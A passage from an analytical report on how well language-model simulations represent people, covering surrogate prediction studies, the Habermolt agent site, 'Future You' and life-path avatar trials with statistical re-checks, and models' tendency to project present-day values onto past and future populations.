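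More recent figures are similar. For dementia, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) found a median accuracy of 71 per cent, although individual results ranged from 33 to 100. In *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025), 667 people over fifty in Switzerland predicted their partners' treatment choices. They got an average of 1.9 out of three right, although more than 80 per cent had said that they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well.

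A simple rule can predict patients' treatment preferences as accurately as their surrogates do. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate again, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule used no information about the individual patient. It was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, compared with 78.4 per cent for surrogates on the same cases. These cases were probably easier to predict than average.

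High agreement can also conceal a complete lack of insight into the individual. In a later study of imagined strokes, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates agreed with patients 96 per cent of the time on whether to accept a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5 per cent of patients wanted the drug, and 97.5 per cent of surrogates predicted that they would. If the researchers had paired patients and surrogates at random, they would still have agreed in

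0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.951

of cases. A statistic called kappa measures how much of the remaining room for improvement the surrogates used:

κ = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) = 0.18.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In another of the study's scenarios it was slightly below zero.

Amina's 80 per cent does not show that it outperforms a relative, who has to predict one person's answer. Amina only had to predict the most common answer, which is much easier when nearly everyone agrees.

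Under some conditions, software can predict a person's treatment preferences better than relatives can. The models in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* were more accurate than people's partners at predicting whether those people would want resuscitation, and were right up to 70.6 per cent of the time. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* adds that many relatives find the task difficult and very stressful, which is a reason to offer them some help.

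But Shalowitz and colleagues give reasons for asking the family that don't depend on accuracy: patients may care who decides for them as well as what is decided, and involving relatives respects their place in the patient's life. These reasons can justify relying on a daughter who is right only two times in three. They don't justify relying on Amina or a simulated shopkeeper, because nobody in Metche or in the shops near the campus chose to be represented that way. Without such a relationship, the use of a simulation has to be justified by its accuracy, and neither project has shown that its simulations are accurate about what people want.

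### When people can correct their own stand-in

On Habermolt, the debating website built by Low and colleagues, each AI agent represents the real user who set it up. The user can correct the agent's notes and opinions, withdraw an opinion, or change how the agent ranked other people's proposals. Once a week, the site emails each user the recent action by their agent that another language model rated most likely to misrepresent them.

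Few people use these powers. Of the 91 people whose agents had posted an opinion through the site's own system, only 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may not have looked. An agent can join debates on its own initiative, so a user may not know about most of them. The weekly check compares the agent's actions with the agent's notes about the user, so an opinion that matches incorrect notes will still pass.

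A correction usually updates the notes and so affects what the agent writes next, but the same mistake remains in earlier debates. The user has to find and fix each one, which takes more work the more active the agent is. The site also cannot distinguish a user who is correcting a mistake from one who has changed her mind, perhaps after reading the debate.

Low and colleagues conclude that designers should try to reduce the need for corrections. One way is to consult people earlier, as in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), where an agent interviews the person it represents about the topic before debating it with other agents. This takes more of the person's time, and saving time was the main attraction of sending an agent.

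Habermolt's safeguards would be difficult to copy in Metche, partly because internet access is poor and partly because no individual refugee can settle whether Amina is accurate. A Habermolt user is the authority on whether her agent got her wrong, but a refugee who complains that Amina is nothing like her can be told that Amina is meant to be somebody else. The complaint would be hard to dismiss only if it came from people who can speak for a large part of the camp, which is a good reason for Albrecht to want organisations, and not just individual refugees, to have the power of approval.

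## Conversations with a simulated future self

A Habermolt user can tell whether her agent has misrepresented her as soon as she reads its opinion, but a thirty-year-old cannot check a simulation of herself at seventy this way because she has not been seventy yet. Several research groups have built software that lets young adults talk to simulations of their possible selves years or decades from now. These researchers mostly wanted to change how people feel and decide today, so they measured those changes and did not design their experiments to test whether the simulated self resembles the person who will eventually exist.

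### The felt connection to a later self

Psychologists call the connection people feel with their later selves future self-continuity. Questionnaires usually measure how similar people feel to their later self, how vividly they can picture it and how positively they regard it. UCLA Anderson Review's *Young Adults, With an AI Bot, Chat With Their 60-Year-Old Selves* describes early research, co-written by the psychologist Hal Hershfield, in which people's brains processed their older self as a stranger. That might help explain why people spend money now that they will need later.

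People who feel more connected to their future selves tend to save more and do better academically, and in one long-running study they reported higher life satisfaction ten years later. These correlations do not show that the connection causes the benefits, because someone with a secure job, for example, may find it easier both to picture being sixty and to save for it.

Researchers therefore tried to strengthen people's connection to their future selves. Some had people write letters to and from their future selves, and others showed them digitally aged pictures of themselves. *Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024) summarises several of these experiments. People who met an aged version of themselves in virtual reality became more willing to wait for a larger sum of money. Bank customers who saw pictures of their future selves were 16 per cent more likely to pay into a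 retirement account than customers who did not. Convicted offenders who role-played a conversation with their aged avatar drank less and overspent less a week later.

An age-progressed photograph shows almost nothing of a person's future beyond wrinkles and grey hair, while a chatbot that simulates that person at sixty also has to fill in the decades in between.

### How Future You makes a sixty-year-old

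Pataranutaporn and colleagues' program, Future You, begins with a questionnaire. Users describe the people who matter most to them, their proudest moments, their low points and their turning points, then the career, finances, family and daily life they would like at sixty. An image model ages a photograph they upload, and GPT-3.5 writes a "future memory", a life story from the point of view of the sixty-year-old.

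The template for this story largely determines how the life turns out. It introduces the user as "a successful" member of the chosen profession and describes the hoped-for home and daily routine as if they were already real. GPT-3.5 then fills in the details. In the researchers' example, a user hopes to teach high school biology in Boston, and the older self, a retired biology teacher, remembers helping a struggling student pass the class and taking pupils to a nature preserve.

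In effect, the persona presents the user's current wishes as those of an older person. A woman who wants to teach at 25 may be happily running a restaurant at 60, but the program has no way to produce that answer. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that Future You may counter the "end-of-history illusion", people's tendency to underestimate how much they will change, by showing users that the details of a life can change while its core stays the same. The program seems at least as likely to strengthen the illusion, since it takes the older self's values from what the user wrote that day and has the older self point out its similarities to the user.

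The older self first introduces itself and briefly mentions that the future may differ from what the user expects. It describes how its youthful dream worked out ("when I was your age...") and tells its happiest family stories. Then the user can ask it anything.

### What the first trial changed

Pataranutaporn and colleagues recruited 400 people aged 18 to 30 and analysed results from 344, excluding those who failed attention checks or had technical problems. They randomly assigned participants to use Future You, to complete its questionnaire without meeting an older self, to chat with a generic assistant, or to do none of these. Everyone answered the same psychological questions on seven-point scales before and after. The table shows the average changes, with group sizes in brackets.

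| Measure | Future You (73) | Questionnaire only (76) | Generic chatbot (103) | None of these (92) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future self-continuity | +0.42 | +0.22 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| – similarity | +0.58 | +0.13 | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| – vividness | +0.47 | +0.33 | +0.15 | +0.10 |
| – positivity | +0.22 | +0.19 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Negative emotion | −0.63 | −0.07 | −0.38 | +0.07 |
| Anxiety | −0.68 | −0.04 | −0.12 | +0.21 |
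| Optimism | +0.24 | +0.14 | +0.26 | +0.09 |

Future You raised people's sense of continuity with their future selves more than any of the alternatives, but the questionnaire alone produced about half the gain, so thinking about life at sixty evidently helps even without a simulation. The conversation had its largest effect on how similar people felt to their older self, which is not very surprising because the program had copied their goals and its messages described how alike they were.

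The generic chatbot also improved people's mood. Its effect on negative emotion was more than half as large as Future You's. Future You reduced anxiety more than the generic chatbot did, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059).

Future You had no clear effect on optimism, self-esteem, self-reflection or how much people considered the future consequences of their actions. The last result is disappointing for anyone who hopes that meeting an older self will encourage saving. The researchers measured these outcomes immediately after the conversation and did not observe later behaviour.

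The two groups that had to complete the long questionnaire ended up smaller than the other two. If people who disliked writing about their lives were more likely to drop out, those who stayed may have been unusually receptive to the exercise.

### Voices, faces and letters

Members of the same team later gave the older self a voice and a moving face. A second paper with the main title *Future You* (Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions in an experiment with 92 adults. (This is Constanze Albrecht, not the Eduardo Albrecht who built "Ask Amina".) One group of 23 exchanged text messages with the older self, another heard it speak in a clone of their own voice, and a third talked to an animated, aged portrait. The control group talked to a generic assistant with a neutral voice.

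After adjustment for starting scores, continuity was higher than in the control group by 0.60 points with text, 0.76 with voice and 0.74 with the animated portrait. The three versions did not differ reliably, though groups of 23 are too small to rule out a modest difference. None of the three groups differed from the control group in mood or hope once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, but the paper's abstract lists emotional well-being and motivation among the gains over the control group.

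Albrecht and colleagues argue that the quality of the language model matters more than whether the older self has a face. They report that Claude 4 scored 40.8 per cent higher than ChatGPT-3.5 when playing the older self. However, the five participants were simulated and GPT-4 scored their conversations, so the result does not show that real users would notice the difference.

Writing a letter may work about as well as talking to a simulation. Jeon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Letters from Future Self*, studied 36 students and recent graduates in South Korea who were exploring careers. In 2024, all of them wrote a letter to themselves in 2027. Twelve then wrote their own reply, twelve received one from GPT-4o, and twelve chatted with a version of ChatGPT playing their future self.

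People were more satisfied with the AI letters than with writing their own (6.4 compared with 5.9 out of seven). But all three groups improved by similar amounts on the outcomes the exercise was meant to affect, such as clarity about career goals and stress about finding work. With twelve people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference, and because everyone did some version of the exercise, it is unclear how much they would have improved without it. Average continuity across the three groups rose from 5.19 to 5.69 immediately afterwards and fell back to 5.33 within a week, whereas the reduction in career stress lasted better.

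One recipient of an AI-written letter from their simulated future self called it "exactly how I would have written it". This is good evidence that the letter resembled the recipient when they read it, but they could not judge whether it resembled who they would be in 2027.

People who chatted were more inclined to treat the software as an adviser, and some treated it as a fortune-teller. One person asked how many years it would take to pass an exam, and the simulated self answered that it would take no more than two. When asked whether to do an internship first, it recommended the exam "from my experience", although it had no experience of either. A reporter for The Independent who tried Future You also compared it to a fairground fortune-teller, mainly because its answers seemed generic.

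### Meeting the selves who chose differently

All of these systems showed people one future. *Possible You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor that lets people explore careers by talking to several possible future selves. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether meeting such selves changes people's decisions.

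The researchers recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28. Each participant named a decision they were unsure about and expected to face within a year. They then gave two options, A and B, and reported which way they were leaning. Most of the decisions concerned education, careers or moving. Participants also described their lives and hopes, as in Future You.

For each option, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the memories of a future self who had chosen it thirty years earlier. The software combined these memories with an aged, animated portrait and a clone of the participant's voice. A participant considering medicine might meet an older self in a lab coat, with a clinic in the background. The conversations lasted about seven to ten minutes in total.

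One group met only the future self who had chosen option A, another met only the one who had chosen option B, and a third met both. A fourth group met both and a future self who had chosen option C, which the system had invented. For example, if a participant was torn between becoming a doctor and becoming an engineer, and had also mentioned a love of teaching, option C might be to become a professor of bioengineering. The control group thought about the decision in their usual way and clicked a button when ready to continue.

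The table gives the results from the December 2025 preprint, with counts calculated from the preprint's percentages. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the avatars had no effect. The preprint used Fisher's exact test, and the final column gives the p-values from the one-sided form of that test.

| What people did | Avatar group | Control group | Reported p | Recalculated p |
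|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to A after meeting A | 7 of 38 (18.4%) | 3 of 37 (8.1%) | 0.068 | 0.17 |
| Moved to B after meeting B | 6 of 39 (15.4%) | 1 or 2 of 37 | 0.054 | 0.06 or 0.15 |
| Moved to A or B after meeting both | 13 of 38 (34.2%) | 4 of 37 (10.8%) | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Chose an option other than A or B after meeting all three | 8 of 40 (20.0%) | 1 of 37 (2.7%) | 0.019 | 0.019 |

The first row doesn't match the reported figure. Ten people in those two groups moved to A. If the avatar made no difference, the chance that seven or more of the ten would be in the avatar group is

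p = Σₖ C(38, k) × C(37, 10 − k) / C(75, 10), for k from 7 to 10,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. This gives 0.118 + 0.039 + 0.007 + 0.001 = 0.165. So a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six, which is weak evidence that meeting a single avatar draws people towards its option.

The second row has a different problem, because Poonsiriwong and colleagues report two figures for the share of controls who moved to B, 5.3 per cent and 2.7 per cent. The lower figure is one person out of 37 and is consistent with the control total in the third row. The higher figure is close to two people, which would make the result no more convincing than the one for A.

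A separate regression across all the groups suggests that people changed their minds more often after meeting any of the avatars. But it counts changes in any direction, so it cannot show that a single avatar moved people towards its own option. It also adjusts for answers people gave after the conversation, which the conversation may have affected.

The other two results are stronger. Both remain below the usual 0.05 threshold in a two-sided test, at about 0.03, although neither would be significant after a strict correction for four comparisons. The trial is reasonable evidence that talking to both older selves can unsettle a decision. But the control group is a weak comparison, because its members could click through as soon as they liked, while everyone else spent at least seven minutes discussing the choice. Seven minutes of good questions from a friend might have had the same effect.

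The result for option C is harder to credit to the avatar. The control group was not offered a third option, so the one person who chose something else had to think of it unaided. People would probably choose an option more often after anyone suggested it. Isolating the avatar's contribution would require another group that read the same suggestion in a single sentence. The result still shows that a language model can propose options that some people prefer to their own, which may be useful in itself.

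No avatar group improved significantly more than the control group in decisional conflict, sense of agency or future self-continuity. Continuity rose by 0.36 points in the control group and by 0.32 to 0.51 points in the avatar groups. People who changed their choice also reported weaker intentions to act on it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that they measured people's intentions, not what they later did. Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?* also cautions that decisions made in the moment may not last.

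### When every path turns out well

The trial measured whether a simulated older self changed what the younger person felt or did, not whether it accurately predicted what the real older person will say. The avatars also couldn't be much of a guide to how a choice would turn out, because the researchers had the model show each option leading to a good life.

Suppose a participant is wondering whether to go to law school. Write G for the possibility that law school would turn out well for her, and S for the event that the simulated lawyer describes a good life. The system produces a contented lawyer whether or not law school would suit her, so P(S | G) and P(S | not G) are both 1. By Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief,

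P(G | S) = P(S | G) × P(G) / [P(S | G) × P(G) + P(S | not G) × P(not G)] = P(G).

Someone considering law school should not become more or less confident in that choice because her simulated future self is a happy lawyer. A happy simulated self who became a teacher would be equally uninformative. She might still get useful details by asking about lawyers' working hours, for example, since the model has probably learned a good deal about them. But its answers would describe lawyers in general, and she could get the same facts from an ordinary chatbot or a lawyer.

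Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the avatars "simulations, not prophecies" and intend them to help people imagine each option at its realistic best, without presuming to know which is better. Peggy Yin, who worked on both projects, similarly describes Future You as a "story search space" in Popular Science's *I spoke to a 60-year-old AI version of myself*.

This is a reasonable defence of the method as an aid to reflection. Someone who tosses a coin over a decision may realise from her disappointment at the result what she wanted, although the result is random. A participant who finds the lawyer's story dull and the teacher's exciting may similarly learn which career she prefers. Participants said they valued the avatars' reasoning and sense of purpose more than their realistic appearance, which fits this use. To show that the method leads to better decisions, though, researchers would have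 to follow people long enough to learn whether they regretted their choices.

The defence also depends on users remembering that the older self is invented, and parts of the design make this harder. The avatar introduces itself as the user from thirty years in the future and offers to discuss "the path I took and how things turned out". In the template for Future You, the sixty-year-old can "give definitive advice", and the paper describes the result as "an accurate future self simulation". The South Korean student who asked about the exam treated the role-play as real.

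Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend showing several futures by default, reminding users during the conversation that each is only one possibility, and letting them correct anything that seems wrong. These precautions are sensible, but the trial did not test whether reminders reduce the avatars' influence. It also included no avatar whose choice had gone badly. An unhappy older self might distress some users, but without one, users cannot rehearse the possibility that they are about to make a mistake. Whoever sets up the system could also exploit the avatars' influence, for instance by having the older self promote particular investments. UCLA Anderson Review reports that the researchers acknowledge this risk.

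Even accurate simulations of older selves might not settle the choice. The philosopher who could have become a folk fiddler would have preferred whichever life he had chosen, so an accurate simulation of each self would recommend its own career. Accuracy would still help if one of them was miserable, but an avatar written to be content cannot reveal that.

### Asking the person who gets there

A real test of accuracy would be to save the simulated answers and ask the person the same questions at the later age. For the life-paths trial, this would mean asking the participants in about 2055, when they will be between 48 and 58. Researchers could ask whether they would make the same choice again or what they regret.

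A high score would mean little without a baseline. The simulation should at least predict better than the participant's own initial guess and the assumption that her answers will stay the same for thirty years. It should also beat a demographic baseline, the usual answers of people with a similar background who are now in their fifties.

The test would also need some participants who never see their simulated selves. If a simulated self who is happy as a lawyer persuades someone to go to law school, the forecast that she will become a lawyer comes true partly because she heard it. Researchers could avoid this by generating an older self for every participant and withholding some of them. Even then, they could check only the path that each person took, so simulations of the other lives she might have led would remain untested.

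Nobody appears to have begun such a test for either Future You or the life-paths trial. It would be expensive, and participants would be hard to trace after thirty years. This is especially true of those in the Future You trial, who agreed only to anonymous use of their data. Following people for a shorter time is feasible, as the ten-year study of life satisfaction shows.

The South Korean experiment offers a much quicker check, because its participants will reach the date of their simulated selves in the middle of 2027. They began the exercise by writing profiles of the job, home, personality and daily activities they expected to have that year. Jeon and colleagues could ask them which details came true, and whether the details the software added were more accurate than the participants' own guesses. The researchers do not seem to have announced a follow-up, although one prediction can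 already be checked. The student who asked about the exam should have passed it by the summer of 2026, according to the simulated self.

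## Why models give people of other times present-day values

Future You simulated its users at age sixty from wishes they had typed in the same day. A citizen of 2100 has no younger self to fill in a questionnaire, so a language model has to take her values from its training. The usual result is present-value anchoring, the tendency of a model to give people of another time the values of its own training period.

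### How the present gets into the answer

Models first pick up values from their training text, because what people value affects what they write. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Killing innocent people is". A model will almost certainly complete it with a condemnation, because nearly all the writers it trained on would have done so. When opinion has changed over time, the model is likewise more likely to express the view that is most common in the text, and most of the text is recent.

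Developers then train the model further on ratings of its answers by people alive today, who tend to reward answers they agree with. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, suggest both causes to explain why GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the latest of three rounds of the World Values Survey better than the earlier two, but they tested neither. *Value Drifts* (2025) shows that training on preferences can substantially change the stances a model expresses. When the training favoured opposing answers, one common method raised the probability of an opposing stance by 0.68 on abortion, but by only 0.10 on family and relationship values.

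A prompt such as "You are a citizen of 2100" gives the model a date but no evidence of how values at that date differ from today's. Its training data includes accounts of 1950 but only speculation about 2100.

### Three ways to get 2100 wrong

Suppose an instructor asks a simulated citizen of 2100 whether raising animals for meat is acceptable. The invented answers in this table illustrate three errors.

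| Error | Illustrative answer |
|---|---|
| Copying today's values | "That's a personal choice, as long as farms treat the animals decently." |
| Extending today's trend in a straight line | "Almost nobody accepts it any more. Every generation ate less meat than its parents." |
| Repeating today's fiction about the future | "I've never seen a live cow. The company sends our protein in tubes." |

These answers are errors because the model would have given them whatever people in 2100 were going to think, even though any of them could turn out to match what those people say.

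Extending a survey trend in a straight line can produce impossible figures. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70.1 per cent of Bangladeshi respondents called army rule a very bad way to govern in 1996, and 38.9 per cent did in 2018. If that fall of 1.4 percentage points a year continued, nobody in Bangladesh would hold this view by 2046, and the share in 2100 would be minus 77 per cent. The trend has to bend at some point, but the two figures don't show when.

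Researchers do not appear to have measured how often models repeat fiction about the future. Models probably do so sometimes, since much of what people have written about daily life in 2100 is fiction. This error is easy to miss because the answer sounds unlike the present. But novelists who write about the future usually write about the worries of their own time, so a strange answer can reflect the present as much as a familiar one does.

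### What old surveys show

Researchers can measure these errors only for the past, where they have real answers for comparison. Saha and colleagues collected 10,360 pairs of survey results from 72 countries, each pair showing how one country answered the same question in two different years between 1985 and 2022. They asked six models, including GPT-5.4, to predict the percentage choosing each option in each year, and set aside the quarter of cases for which each model had the least information.

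Where opinion had shifted between two years, the model's predictions for both years were closer to the same year's real answers in 80 to 87 per cent of pairs, depending on the model. Each prediction was closer to its own year's answers in only 9 to 15 per cent. Some models often gave exactly the same percentages for both years. Naming a year in the prompt improved 20 to 44 per cent of predictions and made about as many worse, although naming the older year helped on average where opinion had changed most.

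In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 40 countries. They used answers to ten survey items to place each country on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. The models placed most countries near their latest surveyed position. But in the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction since about 2000, the models reproduced only 45 to 68 per cent of the typical movement.

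A simple formula describes this kind of shortfall. If v₀ is the share of people who hold a view now and v(t) is the share at another date, an anchored model's estimate is roughly

m(t) = v₀ + r × [v(t) − v₀],

where r is the part of the change that the model captures. A model with r = 1 is correct, and a model with r = 0 copies the present. Suppose that 90 per cent of people accepted raising animals for meat in 2000 and 80 per cent accept it now. A model with r = 0.5 would put the figure for 2000 at 85 per cent. Nobody can work out r for 2100, because v(2100) is unknown.

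Daryani and colleagues also found something close to the straight-line error. In six countries, including Japan, India and Zimbabwe, values had moved one way and then turned back. Across four models and six countries, the models reproduced the reversal in 4 of 24 cases, if success requires a sharp turn and at least half the real movement. Three of the models typically turned by 37 to 58 degrees, compared with 155 degrees for the real path, so they continued in roughly the old direction. Claude turned more sharply but usually moved too little.

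The present-day values that models give people are slightly out of date. When Daryani and colleagues named a country without a year, the models' answers best matched surveys taken on average 4.5 to 7 years before the country's latest one. Liu and colleagues had found that the latest survey matched best, but they averaged across countries and included only those whose opinions the models already fitted well. When Daryani and colleagues checked countries individually, the latest survey was the best match for only 36 to 57 per cent of them. A lag of a few years hardly matters for a simulation of 2100, but it matters more for one of 2040, which is only 14 years away.

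### Writing as someone from 1914

Surveys measure opinions someone thought to ask about. Historians also want to know whether a model can write as a person of another time would have, with the knowledge and attitudes of that time. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested whether a prompt is enough or whether the model has to be fine-tuned (trained further) on old text.

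Researchers gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. A separate program, trained to date prose, then estimated when each continuation was written. The estimates for GPT-4o peaked in the twenty-first century. On a measure that is zero when two sets of dates match, the gap between GPT-4o and the real books was 0.31 with one example in the prompt and 0.35 with twenty, so more examples did not help. Fine-tuning a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, on about 2,000 passages cut the gap to 0.002.

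The dating program probably relied on fairly crude signs of style, so the researchers also used human readers. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One described Alsace, which then belonged to Germany, and another described beriberi, which doctors often blamed on a fungus. They wrote a question for each passage and had the models answer it. In one test, experts judged whether each answer was plausible for 1914. In another, different experts had to pick the real passage from a set that included three models' answers.

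| Source | Judged plausible for 1914 | Picked as the real passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 80% | 30% |
| Book from 1905–1914 | Not tested | 56% |

Fine-tuning clearly helped, and the fine-tuned model cost only $29.50, but readers still picked the real passage almost twice as often as the model's. Without fine-tuning, some answers included remarks that a certain fact was not yet known in 1914, which showed that they were not written then. Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that a reliable simulation may require a model trained from the start on period text.

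The experts found the plausibility test hard, even though they had studied the period. One difficulty was deciding "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" Simulations of the future are likely to be even harder to judge, because their readers have no comparable training.

### Newer models on Chronologic

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and models have since become much better at this. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 866 questions from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. In 359 questions, the model fills in a missing phrase or sentence. In another 273, it writes a short passage, such as a line of dialogue for a character in a novel. The remaining 234 test knowledge, inference, and whether the model declines questions that nobody at the time could have answered.

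Each question comes with a description of whose answer the model should give. In one, the model must say how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India, answering as Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922. Basu held that Indians had begun it themselves, well before Macaulay wrote his memorandum on the subject. An answer that credits Macaulay fits the British colonial government's 1882 education report, so it has the wrong point of view despite belonging to roughly the right era.

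For the writing questions, Claude Sonnet 5 compared each answer with genuine passages and with decoys, some of them partly right. The researchers set the scale so that an average genuine passage scores 90. For style, one smaller program estimated the date of the prose, and another estimated how closely it resembled human writing of the period rather than a language model's imitation. A positive date error in the table means the answers read as too modern.

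| Model | Missing text | Writing | Knowledge | Average date error (years) | Resemblance to human prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 79.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 2.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | −1.9 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4, wrong descriptions | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 | −3.9 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 6.6 | 28.7 |
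| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4.0 | 23.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8 | 60.9 | 98.2 | 14.9 | 27.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 6.6 | 24.0 |
| Talkie, trained on text from before 1930 | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |

In two years, OpenAI's models went from sounding 79 years too modern to being about four years off, and their writing score rose from 26 to over 71. Prompting therefore works much better than it did in 2025. The descriptions contributed to this, since GPT-5.4's writing score fell by almost 14 points when the researchers swapped descriptions between questions.

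Underwood and colleagues found that the best models now have a different fault. They exaggerate whatever makes the period look different from today. Characters in novels say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women become excessively pious. This is probably the nearest measured equivalent of repeating fiction about the future, because the model reproduces a popular image of the time. Reasoning models can often detect the problem. Given one of their own poor answers beside the genuine passage, they rejected their own in 71 to 84 per cent of cases.

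GPT-5.4 was also tested in ChronoCulture, where it understated how far opinion had moved. The two results are compatible, because a model can write a convincing letter from 1884 without being able to estimate how many people in 1884 would have agreed with it. Chronologic's descriptions also often specify the writer's occupation, nationality or genre, which guides a model far more than a year alone.

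### From the past to the future

The causes of anchoring apply to 2100 as much as to 1884. Recent text and present-day raters shape the model whatever date the prompt gives, and a date alone is weak guidance even for years the model has read about. Most of the remedies do not carry over to the future. Models improved on Chronologic with the help of text written in and about the nineteenth century. Fine-tuning and training only on period text both require text from the period, and none exists from 2100. Even for the past, training only on period text may not fully work. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) warns that later social values may have leaked into such a model, where they are hard to detect.

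A model that doesn't know what people of another time value fills the gap with present-day values. A writer did something similar in a 1913 passage that Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens used in 2025. Nobody had yet seen a photograph of a world without air, so he described sunrise on the moon as a rich display of colour, like the sunrises he knew.

An instructor might instead create a population of simulated people with today's values and let them talk to one another until 2100, but their values may barely change. Oswald (2025), in *Artificial Utopia*, calls it an unsolved problem whether models trained on text from particular contemporary cultures can represent a shift in values at all. *Too Human to Model* (2025) warns that agents which play their assigned roles too faithfully may stay the same whatever happens around them. In the simulated conversations of *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*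 (2026), only 1.9 per cent of GPT-4o's personas ended with a different value position from the one they first expressed, even on the stricter count.

Few experiments, if any, have asked models directly what future generations will value. Some researchers have used history to study moral change. *ProgressGym* (2024), for example, covers a millennium of moral progress. But the evidence that models misjudge the values of 2100 is indirect, because it comes from years for which the answers are known. The error for 2100 could be larger, or it could run in the opposite direction if fiction influences models more than anchoring to present-day values does.

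### People make the same mistake

Humans also project the present onto other times. People tend to overestimate how much their future tastes will resemble their current ones, which economists call projection bias. A hungry shopper, for example, may buy too much food for the week. The end-of-history illusion, which the designers of Future You thought their program might counter, is a similar error over longer periods. Both are errors about a person's own future, which she can at least judge by how she has changed in the past.

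The futures researcher Allen Tough tried to speak for future people. In 1993 he imagined five people living on four continents several decades later, and wrote a letter from the future with seven recommendations to the present, including protecting the environment and eliminating nuclear and biological weapons. He also asked students around the world to play future people and send messages back. Kevin Jae, an independent scholar in Toronto, admires Tough's concern but argues that he assumed future generations would want what people want now, so that "the future becomes a mirror to our present". Jae makes the same criticism of exercises in which some members of a group argue on behalf of people not yet born.

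He also gives an example of such an assumption proving badly wrong. In 1947 John Gibson, a Liberal member of Canada's House of Commons, spoke in favour of repealing a law that restricted Chinese immigration, but still warned of a "solemn responsibility" to later generations to "keep this Canada white". Many of the Canadians he claimed to be protecting would be appalled by this.

Jae concludes that no advance in knowledge will reveal what the unborn think. That is persuasive for values like Gibson's, but less so for Tough's letter, because people in 2100 will have an interest in not dying in a nuclear war, whatever else they believe. Tough's mistake was to present such interests as messages from future people when he could have argued for them himself.

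People sometimes exaggerate how much other times differ from their own. They tend to believe that people in the past were kinder and more honest, although surveys taken at the time show little sign of a decline. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people predict the moral judgements of either Talkie, a model trained on text from before 1930, or GPT-5.5. Those who predicted Talkie's judgements showed less of this illusion afterwards. The researchers note that Talkie's answers do not establish what people in 1930 believed.

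### When the present is a fair guide

Some values last, so a simulated citizen who agrees with people today is not necessarily wrong. The data in ChronoCulture support this. Saha and colleagues measured change so that a shift of 0.10 is equivalent to one respondent in ten moving from one end of the answer scale to the other.

| Size of the shift in opinion | Pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
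| 0.03 or less | 2,607 | 25% |
| Between 0.03 and 0.10 | 5,535 | 53% |
| From 0.10 to just under 0.20 | 1,828 | 18% |
| 0.20 or more | 390 | 4% |

Saha and colleagues counted a prediction as accurate if it was within 0.10 of the real answers. By that standard, simply copying one year's result to the other would have given an accurate prediction about 79 per cent of the time, without a language model.

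This is a good argument against treating every familiar answer as a failure, but it has limits over longer periods. The survey years in ChronoCulture are at most 37 years apart, half the time from now to 2100. The benchmark also includes only questions that pollsters thought worth repeating in the same words, so it leaves out anything that became an issue later. Small shifts can also add up. When Daryani and colleagues combined several questions, they classed only four of their 40 countries as having barely changed.

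Copying present-day values may fail in the disputes that most need a forecast. On questions about democracy, the models in ChronoCulture were accurate for both years in 71 per cent of stable pairs from the World Values Survey, but in only 17 per cent of pairs with large shifts. Telling the model that people in 2100 will think differently cannot solve this, because even without such an instruction, the models predicted a noticeable change in 30 to 36 per cent of the cases where real opinion had hardly moved.

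## Testing forecasts of changing values against past surveys

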